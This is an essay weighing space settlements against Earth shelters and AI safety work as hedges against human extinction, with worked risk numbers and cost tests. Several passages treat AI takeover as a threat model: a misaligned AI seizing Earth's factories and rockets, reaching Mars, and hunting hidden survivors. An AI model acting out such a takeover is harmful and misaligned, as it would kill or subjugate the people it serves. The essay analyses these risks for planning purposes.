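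The AI Futures Project has misjudged the pace of AI progress in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by July they had raised that estimate to about 75%. In November they decided that AI was speeding up its own development faster than they had expected. Forecasts that change this much are not reliable to the nearest year, but a settlement would be ready in time only if they were wrong by decades.

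### The two sets of dates compared

Musk gives the earliest dates for a settlement. In July 2026 he hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). He admitted that the number was rather outrageous, since only a dozen or so people have ever been to the Moon. The Chinese outlet TMTPost (2026) reported that he expected the lunar city to be self-sufficient within the same ten years.

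Two weeks later *The Economist* released an interview, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), in which Musk repeated his guess that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and said he thought humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten. By his dates, the lunar refuge would be ready at about the time people lost control. His 2017 estimate for Mars implies that a settlement there would not be independent until the 2070s at the earliest, and Turyshev gives no date.

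A commenter on *Security Among The Stars* expected a partial backup by 2050 to 2060. That backup would not work after an AI takeover, because the settlers would have to return to Earth for machines that the AI was using. A settlement would have to be fully independent to be ready for this risk.

### What an early danger does to the hedge

This example uses invented numbers, not estimates of AI risk, to show how much timing matters. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth over the next hundred years, spread evenly, and a settlement with a q of 0.9 is ready in year 30. Seven of the ten percentage points fall after that year, and the settlement lowers the risk of human extinction by 90% of those seven, or 6.3 points.

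Now suppose that nine of the ten points fall in the first 20 years and the last one is spread evenly over the next 80. By year 30, 70/80 of that last point remains, or 0.875 points, so the settlement removes 0.875 × 0.9, or about 0.8 points. If q against a takeover is 0.1 instead of 0.9, the settlement removes 0.7 points when the risk is spread evenly over the century and about 0.09 when most of it comes early.

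| Settlement | Points removed if the risk is even | Points removed if most of the risk is early |
|---|---|---|
| Ready in year 15, q = 0.9 | 7.65 | 2.93 |
| Ready in year 30, q = 0.9 | 6.30 | 0.79 |
| Ready in year 60, q = 0.9 | 3.60 | 0.45 |
| Ready in year 30, q = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

An early danger or a low q alone cuts the benefit to roughly an eighth or a ninth. Together they cut it to 1/72, and the settlement then removes less than 1% of the risk.

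An early danger also changes the value of speeding up the programme. If most of the risk falls in the first 20 years, moving the readiness date from year 30 to year 20 adds only 0.11 points at a q of 0.9, while each year gained before year 20 adds about 0.4 points. A programme on course to be ready in year 30 therefore gains almost nothing unless it speeds up by more than ten years.

### If powerful AI takes longer than thirty years

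Defenders of settlement can answer that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. Ryan, a sceptical commenter on *Security Among The Stars* who generally prefers shelters on Earth, largely conceded this. He gave more than a 25% chance that AI would take longer than 30 years. The possibility that AI comes first would therefore reduce the value of a settlement by less than a factor of four, which he did not consider much of a reduction.

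His reasoning is sound, and the reduction in risk can still be large. If a quarter of a 10% risk fell after the readiness date, a settlement with a q of 0.1 would remove a quarter of a percentage point, or 1 in 400. That is more than three times what a perfect settlement, ready today, would remove from the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from nuclear war. But Ryan made his estimate a few years ago, and someone persuaded by the newer forecasts would use a much lower figure than 25%. The commenter who defended settlement suspected that groupthink and self-selection had made people in the effective altruism community expect AI too soon. That may be true, but Todd's comparison suggests that over the past 18 months most people expected it too late.

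### If robots build the settlement

A second reply is that AI and robots could build a settlement far faster than people could. In September Musk predicted that industry on the Moon and Mars would more than double every year until it reached natural limits (Rochefort 2026, *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*). If capacity doubled each year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years and a thousandfold in ten. In Turyshev's much slower examples, capacity grows by 5% or 10% a year after allowing for worn-out equipment, and a tenfold increase takes 46 or 23 years respectively.

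Turyshev also shows why intelligence alone may not remove the delays. In one of his examples, software that diagnoses a fault in one hour instead of eight shortens a repair from 18 hours to 11. If the repair has to wait 30 days for a part, the same software shortens it from 738 hours to 731, a saving of less than 1%. On Mars, the wait for a part from Earth could be more than two years. Robots also still build slowly. In a trial on Earth, three of them needed about 100 hours of operation, spread over several weeks, to assemble a structure about a metre across. These limits are not permanent, since a much more capable AI might design machines that need fewer kinds of parts. But it could not shorten the time the first children born on Mars would need to grow up.

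Even if Musk is right about the speed, an AI that could build and run an independent town on Mars could also run the power stations and factories on Earth, where parts are close at hand and machines don't have to survive Martian dust. It would probably be able to operate without people on Earth before the settlers could survive without Earth's help. The settlers would then need refuge from the same system that built their town, including the plants that supply their air.

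If the AI reliably did what people wanted, it would be excellent at building, and a settlement might become cheap. It could also speed up vaccine development, search for asteroids and help contain more dangerous AIs, which would reduce the risks a settlement is meant to hedge against. A cheap settlement might still be worth having, but the prospect of one is a reason to wait for such an AI rather than build at today's prices. Ryan similarly wrote that encouraging settlement after such a change in technology did not seem very important.

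The reply works best if there is a long period in which AI is good enough to build a settlement but too limited to take over. Legg's gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI would contain one to three launch windows to Mars. Under the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the gap could be shorter than the 26 months between windows. A short period could be more useful for settling the Moon, since ships can leave for it every ten days, but a settlement there would also be easier for an AI on Earth to attack.

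An advocate of settlement can't assume both that advanced AI will arrive late and that highly capable robots will speed up construction. If AI progress is slow enough to leave thirty years, people will probably have to do most of the building without such robots, which will delay the settlement too.

### If people slow AI down

Deliberately slowing AI would give settlers more time, and Anthropic recently provided a small example. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model. Lotz (2026) reports the disclosure in *Anthropic CEO reports training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and StanislavKrym (2026) quotes it in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve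 the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

It may well be for a company in a race, but the world would need 260 such six-week delays in a row to gain thirty years for a settlement. That assumes each pause holds back advanced AI by the full six weeks, but Anthropic's other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pause will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. At three days each, gaining thirty years would take about 3,650 pauses.

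Amodei also proposes a law that would bar companies from using a much stronger new model to improve later ones during its first 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by three and a half to five months. These delays would help people test a model's safety, but they would make no practical difference to whether a city on Mars could be ready in time.

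Much longer delays would need agreement between governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Lifland wants companies to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, measures taken by one country will not allow enough time for safety research, let alone settlement.

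Even a treaty might add little to the hedge's value unless it lasted a long time. In the example with an early danger and a q of 0.9, delaying the whole risk by ten years raises the settlement's benefit only from 0.79 to 0.90 points, because the worst period would end just as the settlement became ready. A twenty-year delay raises it to 4.95 points.

Safety researchers would have those twenty years too, and if they succeeded, everyone on Earth would be protected. The best argument for building a settlement during a long pause is that the treaty might fail. A city that matured while the treaty held would offer some protection if it did, but its chance of surviving a takeover would still be low.

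### Whether settlement competes with AI safety work

*Security Among The Stars* lists rogue AI among the dangers that spreading to other planets does not affect. Its author still wants people who worry about extinction to take an interest in settlement. He expects curiosity, profit and national rivalry to drive it with or without them, so they could try to make it safer while plans are at an early stage. This would cost them far less than building a city themselves.

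Ryan doubted that this was the best use of effort. He thought a commercially viable settlement within 40 years was so unlikely that extra work could barely change the odds, and he suspected that work on AI might be worth more. He also objected that plenty of people were already working on settlement. If returns diminish as a field grows, an extra dollar does the most good where spending is low. One common assumption is that doubling a field's budget always brings the same benefit. A dollar added to a field that spends $100 million a year would then do forty times as much good as a dollar added to an equally promising field that spends $4 billion.

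His opponent replied that big engineering projects often follow an S-shaped curve, on which early money achieves little, later money achieves a lot, and returns fall only near the end. Settlement might still be near the start of the steep part. This is a fair objection to using a field's size as a shortcut for estimating returns, but it doesn't show where settlement is on the curve. The same commenter argued that AI safety is less neglected than people claim, because some 25 million technology workers already have the job of getting programs to do what they intend. That argument is much less convincing, because fixing a payroll program teaches engineers little about controlling a system that might hide its aims.

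Space settlement and AI safety compete less than their totals suggest. Most of the money investors put into SpaceX would not have gone to AI safety, and a specialist in rocket engines cannot easily switch to studying language models. AI companies can move suitable people into safety work much faster. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to alignment and safety. The two causes do compete for donors choosing between grants and for young scientists choosing a career.

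Within SpaceX, settlement competes mainly with AI development. Ma (2026), in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, reports that Musk's plan for AI data centres in orbit needs about 10,000 launches a year. SpaceX set a company record in 2025 with 165 orbital launches. A fleet able to make 10,000 launches a year could later carry settlers, but until then each ship used to launch computers is unavailable for Mars.

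Turyshev gives a test for comparing settlement with an alternative, though not an estimate of which is more cost-effective. Leaving other benefits aside, the dearer programme is worth choosing only if

**V × p × (q − e) > extra cost**

Here V is the value people place on avoiding extinction, p is the probability of the disaster, and e is the share of the risk that the alternative would remove. If the extra cost is a thousandth of V, e is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the settlement is the better choice only if p is above 0.25%. If q is 0.6, p must be above 1%. If q is no higher than e, a more expensive settlement cannot be the better choice on survival grounds, however likely the disaster is.

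For a settlement that is not yet ready, the fair comparison is between e and the share of the whole risk the settlement would remove. In the worked example, that share is 63% with an even risk and a q of 0.9, but less than 1% with an early risk and a q of 0.1. Safety work that lowered the danger from 10% to 9.9% would reduce the risk slightly more than the settlement in the second case, and it would also save the people on Earth.

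It is very hard to estimate how much safety a given sum can buy, and the spending could even reduce safety. Musk meant OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, but he told *The Economist* that it and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had ended up accelerating AI, which "wasn't really my intention".

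## Shelters on Earth compared with settlements in space

A shelter on Earth is a closer alternative to a space settlement than AI safety work is, because both are meant to keep a few people alive while everyone else dies, whereas AI safety work is meant to prevent the disaster. Ryan, the sceptic who commented on *Security Among The Stars*, guessed that very good shelters would be "wildly cheaper and easier" than settlements and offer most of the same benefits. Some of Musk's defenders agree that shelters would be cheaper. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, an Oxford blog post answering an *Economist* article that called fears of extinction "claptrap", argues that the fears are reasonable but that refuges on Earth would cost little compared with settling Mars.

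### Islands that close their borders

The cheapest refuges are places that already have people, farms and ports. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. The later *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combines 14 national indicators into a score from 0 to 1, which ranks the countries but is not a probability of survival. Australia scores highest at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58.

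The main drawback of such a refuge is the loss of trade and travel while its borders are closed. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* finds that closing them can be worthwhile in a very severe pandemic if closure has some chance of working. The longer the closure lasts, the more deaths it has to prevent to be worthwhile. A refuge need not be an island. China, despite its long land borders, and Western Australia both worked as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19, according to a study covered in TerraDaily's *How will humans survive a global catastrophe?*

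Some islands could also feed themselves in a nuclear winter. Boyd and Wilson applied the crop losses modelled by Xia's team to 38 island nations and found that five could still produce enough food in the worst case: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. They worry more about losing trade. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, has closed its only refinery and moves nearly all its food by road, so it might return to something like eighteenth-century farming. That would be a disaster for New Zealanders, but a country of farmers would still prevent human extinction.

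No country is safe from every catastrophe. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents in *No Place to Hide?* and found that Australia could withstand the widest range of catastrophes but would still need continued trade. They also found conflicts between many of the qualities that help a country withstand catastrophes.

In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green describe their ideal refuge as an island with 100 to 1,000 people, thousands of kilometres from any large settlement, with fertile soil, a harbour and a mountain high enough for people to escape a giant wave. Its people could survive a pandemic, fallout or several years of failed harvests elsewhere. But migrating birds could bring influenza, and ships might bring infected or armed survivors.

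### Sealed bunkers and submarines

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, set a stricter standard, surface independence, which requires a refuge to be completely isolated from Earth's surface, whether underground, under water or in space. They also want people to live in the refuge all the time, because a disaster may come without warning.

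Food and heat are the main difficulties underground. By Turyshev's figures, each settler needs 11.8 kilowatts, about three quarters of it for growing crops indoors. A bunker that fed 1,000 people the same way would have to get rid of nearly 12 megawatts of heat, and rock carries heat away slowly. Stored food avoids most of this problem and is far more practical for a stay of ten years. A thousand people eat roughly 2,200 tonnes of dry food in that time, which costs a few million dollars at bulk prices.

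Nick D and Rob S modeled their closed shelter on a large office building that cost about $1 billion and had enough space for 4,000 families, or about 16,000 people. This price excludes food production and power, and the building would also have to keep its air breathable. In Biosphere 2, bacteria in the rich soil helped lower the oxygen level from 20.9% to 14.5% in 16 months, and at the lowest levels the crew struggled with simple arithmetic. Biosphere 2's chief engineer, William Dempster, told Nick D and Rob S that a shelter which also had to supply its own energy and last for generations would be "orders of magnitude more challenging".

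A nuclear submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water, and the sea cools it. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, suggest starting with the submarines that navies already have. For $1 million to $100 million, navies could add more women to the crews and stock seeds, tools and textbooks. The next step would be to convert a retired submarine by painting it yellow to show that it is peaceful, removing its weapons and filling the space with food.

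| Refuge | People | Time without supplies | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small remote island | 100 to 1,000 | Indefinite, with simple technology | – |
| Private bunkers on sale around 2010 | 8 to 200 each | 6 months to 5 years | – |
| Converted submarine | 100 to 300 | 6 months | Up to $1 billion |
| New submarine built as a refuge | 200 to 500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| Very large "ark" submarine | 2,000 to 5,000 | 10 to 100 years | $20 billion to $100 billion |
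| Independent city on Mars | 1 million | Indefinite | $100 billion to $10 trillion |

The last estimate is Musk's, as Nick D and Rob S report it. At $100,000 to $10 million per person, Mars looks no more expensive than a submarine. But a hedge against extinction needs only enough people to start again, so the total cost matters more. On these figures, Mars costs 50 to 5,000 times as much as a new refuge submarine. Nick D and Rob S scaled Musk's estimate down to 16,000 people and got $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone. Even this estimate favors Mars too much, because a town of 16,000 would probably still need chips and medicines from Earth.

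The submarine prices are also rough estimates. Turchin and Green put a fleet of ten at $100 billion, five times the price of ten single boats. The cheaper boats would have to surface within a few years, so they suit disasters that pass quickly. The ark, which is unlike anything yet built, is meant for contamination that lasts decades.

### How much a refuge adds

The philosopher Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubts that even a well-built shelter would make much difference. In his view, a shelter helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that other survivors could not. He thinks most disasters would not meet the second or third condition. For example, a runaway AI would destroy the shelter along with everyone else, while an earthquake would leave so many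 people alive that nobody would need the shelter.

Beckstead also points out that the world already has many accidental refuges. Swiss bunkers have room for the country's whole population, with four and a half months of food. American submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days with over 100 people aboard. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without modern industry, and he thinks it would be very hard for a single catastrophe to kill all of them.

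Beckstead finds only two proposed disasters in which the people in a shelter might plausibly be the only survivors. One is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. The other is a cobalt bomb, a hypothetical nuclear weapon that would spread radioactive cobalt around the world. That cobalt loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, so a thousandfold drop would take about 53 years, far longer than the food in most shelters would last. No one is publicly known to have built such a bomb, and Beckstead doubts that it could spread the cobalt evenly enough to kill everyone.

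After a famine or a collapse of society, a refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's remaining food and skills. It might still help if secrecy protected its food, or if its residents could work together while other survivors were scattered. Beckstead would rather spend the money on biosecurity, nuclear security and ways to produce food quickly in an emergency.

Most of this criticism applies to settlements as well. If farmers in New Zealand live through a nuclear winter, humanity needs neither a bunker nor a Mars city to survive it. A settlement has an advantage when Earth stays deadly for longer than any shelter can last. Turchin and Green's island paper gives three examples: a very large asteroid impact, several lethal diseases persisting in the environment, and massive, irreversible warming. Mirror bacteria might be a fourth, because people in a filtered building on Earth would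 have to keep them out forever, while Mars would be free of them unless a ship brought some.

### What Turyshev's comparison implies

Turyshev's test from the previous section puts a price on this advantage. Rearranged, it gives the lowest probability of a disaster at which a settlement is worth its price on survival grounds:

**p > (extra cost ÷ V) ÷ (q − e)**

Here V is still the value of avoiding extinction, and e is the chance that the shelter works. In Turyshev's example, the extra cost is a thousandth of V and e is 0.5. The threshold probability is then 0.001 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25%, if q is 0.9, and 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or 1%, if q is 0.6. Cutting q by a third quadruples the threshold probability because the extra money buys only the difference between q and e. If the settlement cost $1 trillion more than the shelter, V would be $1,000 trillion, or eight to nine years of the world's economic output.

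Turyshev does not apply the test to estimates of particular threats. The next table shows the results of doing so, assuming that a shelter works half the time against each threat and that both refuges are ready today.

| Threat | Assumed q | Probability needed | Ord | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 0.9 | 0.25% | 0.0001% | Under 0.0043% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.9 | 0.25% | 0.01% | Under 0.0043% |
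| Nuclear war | 0.9 | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.6 | 1% | 3.3% | 0.01% |

Only engineered pandemics pass the test, and only on Ord's estimate. Testing each threat separately slightly understates the settlement's value, because one city would protect against all four for a single price. The fair test is whether the sum of p × (q − e) across all four exceeds 0.1%. The sum is 0.37% on Ord's odds, nearly all of it from pandemics, but only about 0.03% on the superforecasters' odds, a third of the threshold.

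People who care strongly about future generations will say that V is far too low. If it were a hundred times higher, the required probability would drop to 0.0025% for a q of 0.9. By Ord's odds, supervolcanoes and nuclear war would then exceed that threshold, but asteroids still would not. A higher V also justifies more spending on shelters, however. If three shelters each had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 87.5%. At the original V, this would raise the required probability for a settlement with a q of 0.9 from 0.25% to 4%. The same disaster might cause all three shelters to fail, so the real gain would be smaller.

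Shelters have an even greater advantage in timing than in price. Suppose that a shelter with an e of 0.5 is ready in ten years, a settlement with a q of 0.9 is ready in sixty, and the risk is spread evenly over a century. The shelter removes 45% of the century's risk and the settlement 36%, so the settlement, which is also more expensive, is the worse choice whatever the values of V and p. To remove more of the risk than the shelter, the settlement would have to be ready in less than 50 years.

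### Whether settlements stay sealed and funded

Defenders of settlement reply that real shelters would perform much worse than designed, because people like the bunker resident with the pizza would break the seal. John Schilling, commenting on the debate between Nick D and Rob S, added that a shelter on Earth could match the isolation of Mars only by imposing it as a policy. He did not expect much from a shelter that people could enter and leave freely, with a plan to lock the doors on the last day.

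This objection is strong against comfortable bunkers but weak against submarines, whose crews already live sealed in for months and would notice a leak at once. Engineers can make a bunker safer by keeping the air pressure slightly higher inside than outside, so that air flows out through any gap. A well-sealed settlement on Mars would also be vulnerable, because an infected passenger could arrive by ship. The objection still justifies a lower e for a shelter whose residents go home at weekends.

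The lack of funding is a more serious problem. *Security Among The Stars* reports no known shelter built specifically to save humanity, though it says a seed vault, military bunkers and submarines might come close. Turchin and Green thought a converted submarine could be ready by 2025, but no navy has made one. The shelters that governments planned that year were for wartime attacks. Norway's government proposed bringing back a rule that large new buildings must include a shelter, and Germany's civil protection office wanted to turn tunnels, underground stations and car parks into shelter for a million people. Such places help people survive an air raid, but they are not stocked to last through a pandemic or a nuclear winter.

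In the debate between Nick D and Rob S, the defender of settlement conceded that people should build shelters on Earth first. The defender of shelters then conceded the whole debate, because a government can close a shelter whenever it loses interest, while bringing thousands of settlers home would cost billions of dollars over several years.

A government could abandon people on Mars simply by ending payments for cargo, though this would be cruel. NASA cancelled the last three planned Apollo landings as its budget shrank, and a Mars city would need support for much longer than Apollo did. Until the city could survive without supplies from Earth, a loss of funding could kill the settlers. An endowment can protect a shelter's funding from politics. If it held $1 trillion and earned 3% a year, it would pay for fifteen of Turchin and Green's new submarines every year. Nobody has offered anything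 like that sum for either a shelter or a settlement.

### Whether a settlement could pay for itself

A better reply is that people will build settlements for other reasons too, so their value as a hedge should not have to justify the whole cost. Turyshev's full formula accounts for this by subtracting any extra benefits from the extra cost. If a settlement costs $1 trillion more than a shelter and earns $900 billion more from other uses, its survival value has to justify only the remaining $100 billion. This cuts the required probabilities in his example by 90%, to 0.025% and 0.1%.

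A commenter on *Security Among The Stars* imagined settlers earning a living from low-gravity research, art or web development, and spending much of their income on making their home safer. But web developers seem to have little reason to pay the cost of living on Mars. Another commenter, responding to *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, noted that Antarctica, which is far less hostile, has no economically self-supporting settlement. Turyshev warns against counting sales between projects that depend on one another as evidence of new customers. SpaceX's planned lunar factories would have outside customers if people on Earth bought the computing that the factories made possible.

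Profit might also make a settlement a worse refuge. Cheap transport makes it easier to earn money in space, but it makes importing a pump cheaper than building a pump factory. Turyshev points out this conflict, and *Security Among The Stars* likewise describes a trade-off between a settlement's economic viability and its safety.

Baum and his co-authors suggest attaching refuges to space missions that governments or companies would fly anyway. This is the strongest form of the economic argument, because the only cost to justify is that of making an existing city independent. If that cost were $100 billion, the required probabilities would again be a tenth of those in Turyshev's example. But the same reasoning applies to islands. Australians and New Zealanders have already paid for their farms, hospitals and ports, so preparing those countries to live without trade would require buying only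 what they lack, such as fuel plants and stocks of spare parts.

### Whether only a settlement could start a second civilisation

The same defender of settlement argued that even if a bunker works perfectly, its residents can at best help humanity recover some lost ground. A settlement could keep growing, and he thought it would surpass the best bunker system within a century or two.

Unless Earth stays uninhabitable, people who leave a shelter will have air, soil, water and the contents of every city. If a population of 500 survivors grew by 2% a year, it would reach a million in about 380 years. Unlike settlers in space, the survivors would not have to build pressurised living space for each new person.

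Settlers in space would have a better chance of keeping modern industry than survivors in a shelter on Earth. Beckstead quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks a hundred survivors on Earth might have to start again as hunter-gatherers. Hanson would therefore fill a refuge with people who already live by hunting and gathering or subsistence farming. An independent settlement would already run factories and train engineers, so it would not have to repeat thousands of years of development, during which a second disaster might strike. But becoming independent is the hardest part of settlement, and until that happens, a prepared Australia is a better candidate for a second civilisation than any town on Mars.

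### Storing knowledge on the Moon

An archive could help survivors recover lost skills without the expense of a city. Musk recently proposed one, and *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) suggests storing 30 million books, about 85 million journal articles, 540,000 films, genetic data from known species and recent images of Earth. Like an aircraft's black box, the archive would also record the events that led to the disaster.

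The whole collection is about 11 petabytes (11 million gigabytes), of which books take up less than 1%. Engineers could load the existing files before launch and send updates from Earth by laser. In a 2013 demonstration, NASA's laser link carried 622 megabits a second from lunar orbit to Earth, but only 20 megabits a second in the other direction. Even the slower link could keep up with new books, articles and films if it worked a little over half the time, though not with all the satellite images taken each year.

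Storing information is therefore easier than using it to recover. Ezell and his colleagues intend the archive for people already living on the Moon, who could repair it and would not need to send its contents back to Earth. They accept that recovery would depend on how self-sufficient those settlers were. If the settlers ran out of air filters, instructions for making new ones would be useless without the materials and machines. Producing a living plant from a genome stored on a disk would also take a laboratory more advanced than any that exists today.

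If the Moon has no settlers, an archive there has to reach survivors on Earth, who might not know it exists. In 2019 the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon carrying a 30-million-page library etched on thin metal discs. The Memory of Mankind project stores its records on ceramic tablets in a salt mine, which survivors could reach without a rocket and read without a computer. A lunar copy is worth having as a supplement to copies on Earth if a mission has room for it.

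### Shelters and AI takeover

Shelters on Earth would probably fail in an AI takeover, as Beckstead expects. Nick D and Rob S thought that shelters on Earth could survive everything a settlement could, except a rogue AI or self-copying machines that consumed the planet. This exception overstates how safe settlements would be, since an AI that controlled Earth's rockets could also reach Mars.

A hidden shelter might protect people from a hostile AI slightly better than a bunker whose location is known. Turchin and Green suggest that the AI might decide that hunting down small groups in remote places would take too many resources, as long as they posed no immediate threat, though it could still hunt them later. They also imagine an army of drones that attacks people because of a computer virus or a mistaken command. People on a remote island without robots could wait until the drones ran out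 of fuel or ammunition. Waiting is a good plan against machines that cannot maintain themselves, but a superintelligence that controlled Earth's factories could keep searching. People in a submarine could hide from it only until their food ran out.

If shelters have no chance against a takeover, e is zero. If a settlement ready today has a q of 0.02, and the extra cost is still a thousandth of V, the settlement is worth choosing when the chance of an extinction-level takeover is above 0.001 ÷ 0.02, or 5%. Ord's 10% for AI could exceed that threshold if most of it meant extinction, but the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low. The total failure of shelters against AI would therefore strengthen the case for settlement, even though the settlement itself would fail 98% of the time.

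That result depends on the settlement being ready today. In the earlier example where the danger comes early, only 8.75% of the risk remained by year 30, when the settlement was ready. With a q of 0.02, the settlement would then remove 0.175% of the whole risk, and the chance of extinction through AI would have to exceed 57% to justify the cost. If a hidden shelter could remove the same 0.175%, the more expensive settlement would have no advantage, however likely extinction through AI was.

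## Whether spreading through space lowers the total risk over centuries

By most of those estimates, one settlement is poor value as insurance, but many advocates want it mainly as a first step. They hope people will go on to settle so many worlds that no single disaster could end humanity.

### The time of perils

In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan wrote that any civilisation that discovers science soon gains the power to destroy itself. Some, he wrote, limit how they use that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Philosophers now use "time of perils" for the claim that the risk of extinction is high today but will become very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation has to become spacefaring to stay alive.

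The philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on this claim in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a model in which every century of human life is equally valuable and carries the same extinction risk, r. The number of further centuries humanity can expect is then

**(1 − r) / r**

In a model where the risk of extinction is the same every century, humanity survives an average of four more centuries if that risk is 20%, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Removing a tenth of the present century's risk adds only a tenth of a century to that average, however high the risk is, because the full risk returns in the next century.

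The result is very different if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, it is worth 2.8, and if it lasts fifty, only 0.1. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending a great deal on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

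Settling space would therefore be enormously valuable if it ended the dangerous period quickly, but Thorstad doubts that it can. It would protect people from natural disasters, but these make up only a tiny part of the total risk Ord estimates. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that controls Earth but cannot overcome a few settlers on Mars, or terrorists who kill everyone on Earth but cannot get their pathogen to Mars. People living around many different stars might have years of warning before some disasters reached them, but he expects settling those stars to take many millennia. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity's chance of lasting even 50 centuries is about 1 in 70,000.

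Thorstad is too quick to dismiss the protection against pandemics, since a disease would have to reach a settlement by spacecraft. But that protection makes little difference to the total risk. With Ord's odds for engineered pandemics and the q of 0.6 used earlier, a Mars settlement ready today would cut the total risk from 16.7% to 14.7%. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity could expect 5.8 more centuries instead of 5. His argument is much weaker for anyone who thinks the risk is low to begin with. At 1% a century, close to the superforecasters' estimate, humanity has a 60% chance of lasting 50 centuries, plenty of time to reach other stars.

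Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, objects that a long future requires only a few settlements to survive, perhaps by cutting off contact. Rendall also points out that Thorstad leaves out AI. Thorstad acknowledges this in a footnote, setting aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by managing every other danger. This is a large omission from a paper about the long-run future, but including that possibility would do little for the case for settlement, because AI would then be what made people safe.

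### Local and shared risk

The argument for many worlds depends on how much of the danger they share. Let L be the chance that a world loses all its people in a given century through a disaster of its own, and let S be the chance of a shared disaster that kills everyone everywhere. With n worlds, the chance of extinction in a century is

**S + (1 − S) × Lⁿ**

The table applies this to two cases in which living only on Earth is about equally dangerous. The expected future is the number of further centuries given by Thorstad's formula.

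| | One world | Two worlds | Ten worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly local danger (L = 10%, S = 1%) | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Expected future in centuries | 8 | 49 | 99 |
| Mostly shared danger (L = 1%, S = 9%) | 9.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Expected future in centuries | 9 | 10 | 10 |

A second world removes more than four fifths of the risk in the first case and less than a tenth in the second. Eight more worlds help a little in the first case and not at all in the second, because only the shared risk is left.

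These figures assume that survivors resettle any lost world before the next century begins. Without resettlement, ten worlds with a local risk of 10% per century and no shared risk would all be empty after about 28 centuries on average. To keep the benefit, each world would need to be able to found new settlements as well as live without imports.

The benefit of spreading out depends most on whether an AI catastrophe would reach every settled world. Suppose that it would, that every other catastrophe would stay on one world, and that Ord's odds, including 10% for AI, apply in every century. Even with a hundred worlds, humanity would then face a 10% risk per century and could expect to survive nine more centuries instead of five. If an AI catastrophe also stayed on one world, settling a hundred would bring the total risk close to zero. Under the same assumptions as in the first case, the superforecasters'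 lower estimates of 1% in total and 0.38% for AI imply that spreading out would extend humanity's expected future from 99 centuries to about 260, with AI accounting for all the remaining risk.

But the danger from AI may come only once, in a transition after which people either have AI they can trust or are dead. Suppose this century carries a 10% risk from AI and later centuries carry none, while other dangers add a local risk of 7% in every century. If humanity survives the transition, it can expect about 13 more centuries on one world and about 200 on two. A settlement programme that offered no protection against AI would then lose only about a tenth of its long-run value. If instead people can build a new misaligned AI in any century, the shared risk never goes away and more planets cannot reduce it. The long-run case for settlement therefore depends heavily on whether people can make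 AI safe by other means.

More worlds also mean more places where somebody could start a shared disaster. Suppose each world has a 10% local risk per century, plus a 1% chance of releasing something that reaches all the others, such as a misaligned AI or machines that copy themselves. The total risk of extinction per century falls from 10.9% for one world to 3.0% for two, then climbs back to 9.6% for ten. With twelve worlds it is 11.4%, higher than if everyone had stayed on Earth.

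### The case that settlement adds danger

Some critics think the new dangers would outweigh the old ones. The best-known argument is in a 2018 paper by the philosopher Émile Torres, published under the name Phil Torres. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes its conclusion that, in settling space, "the longer the delay, the better".

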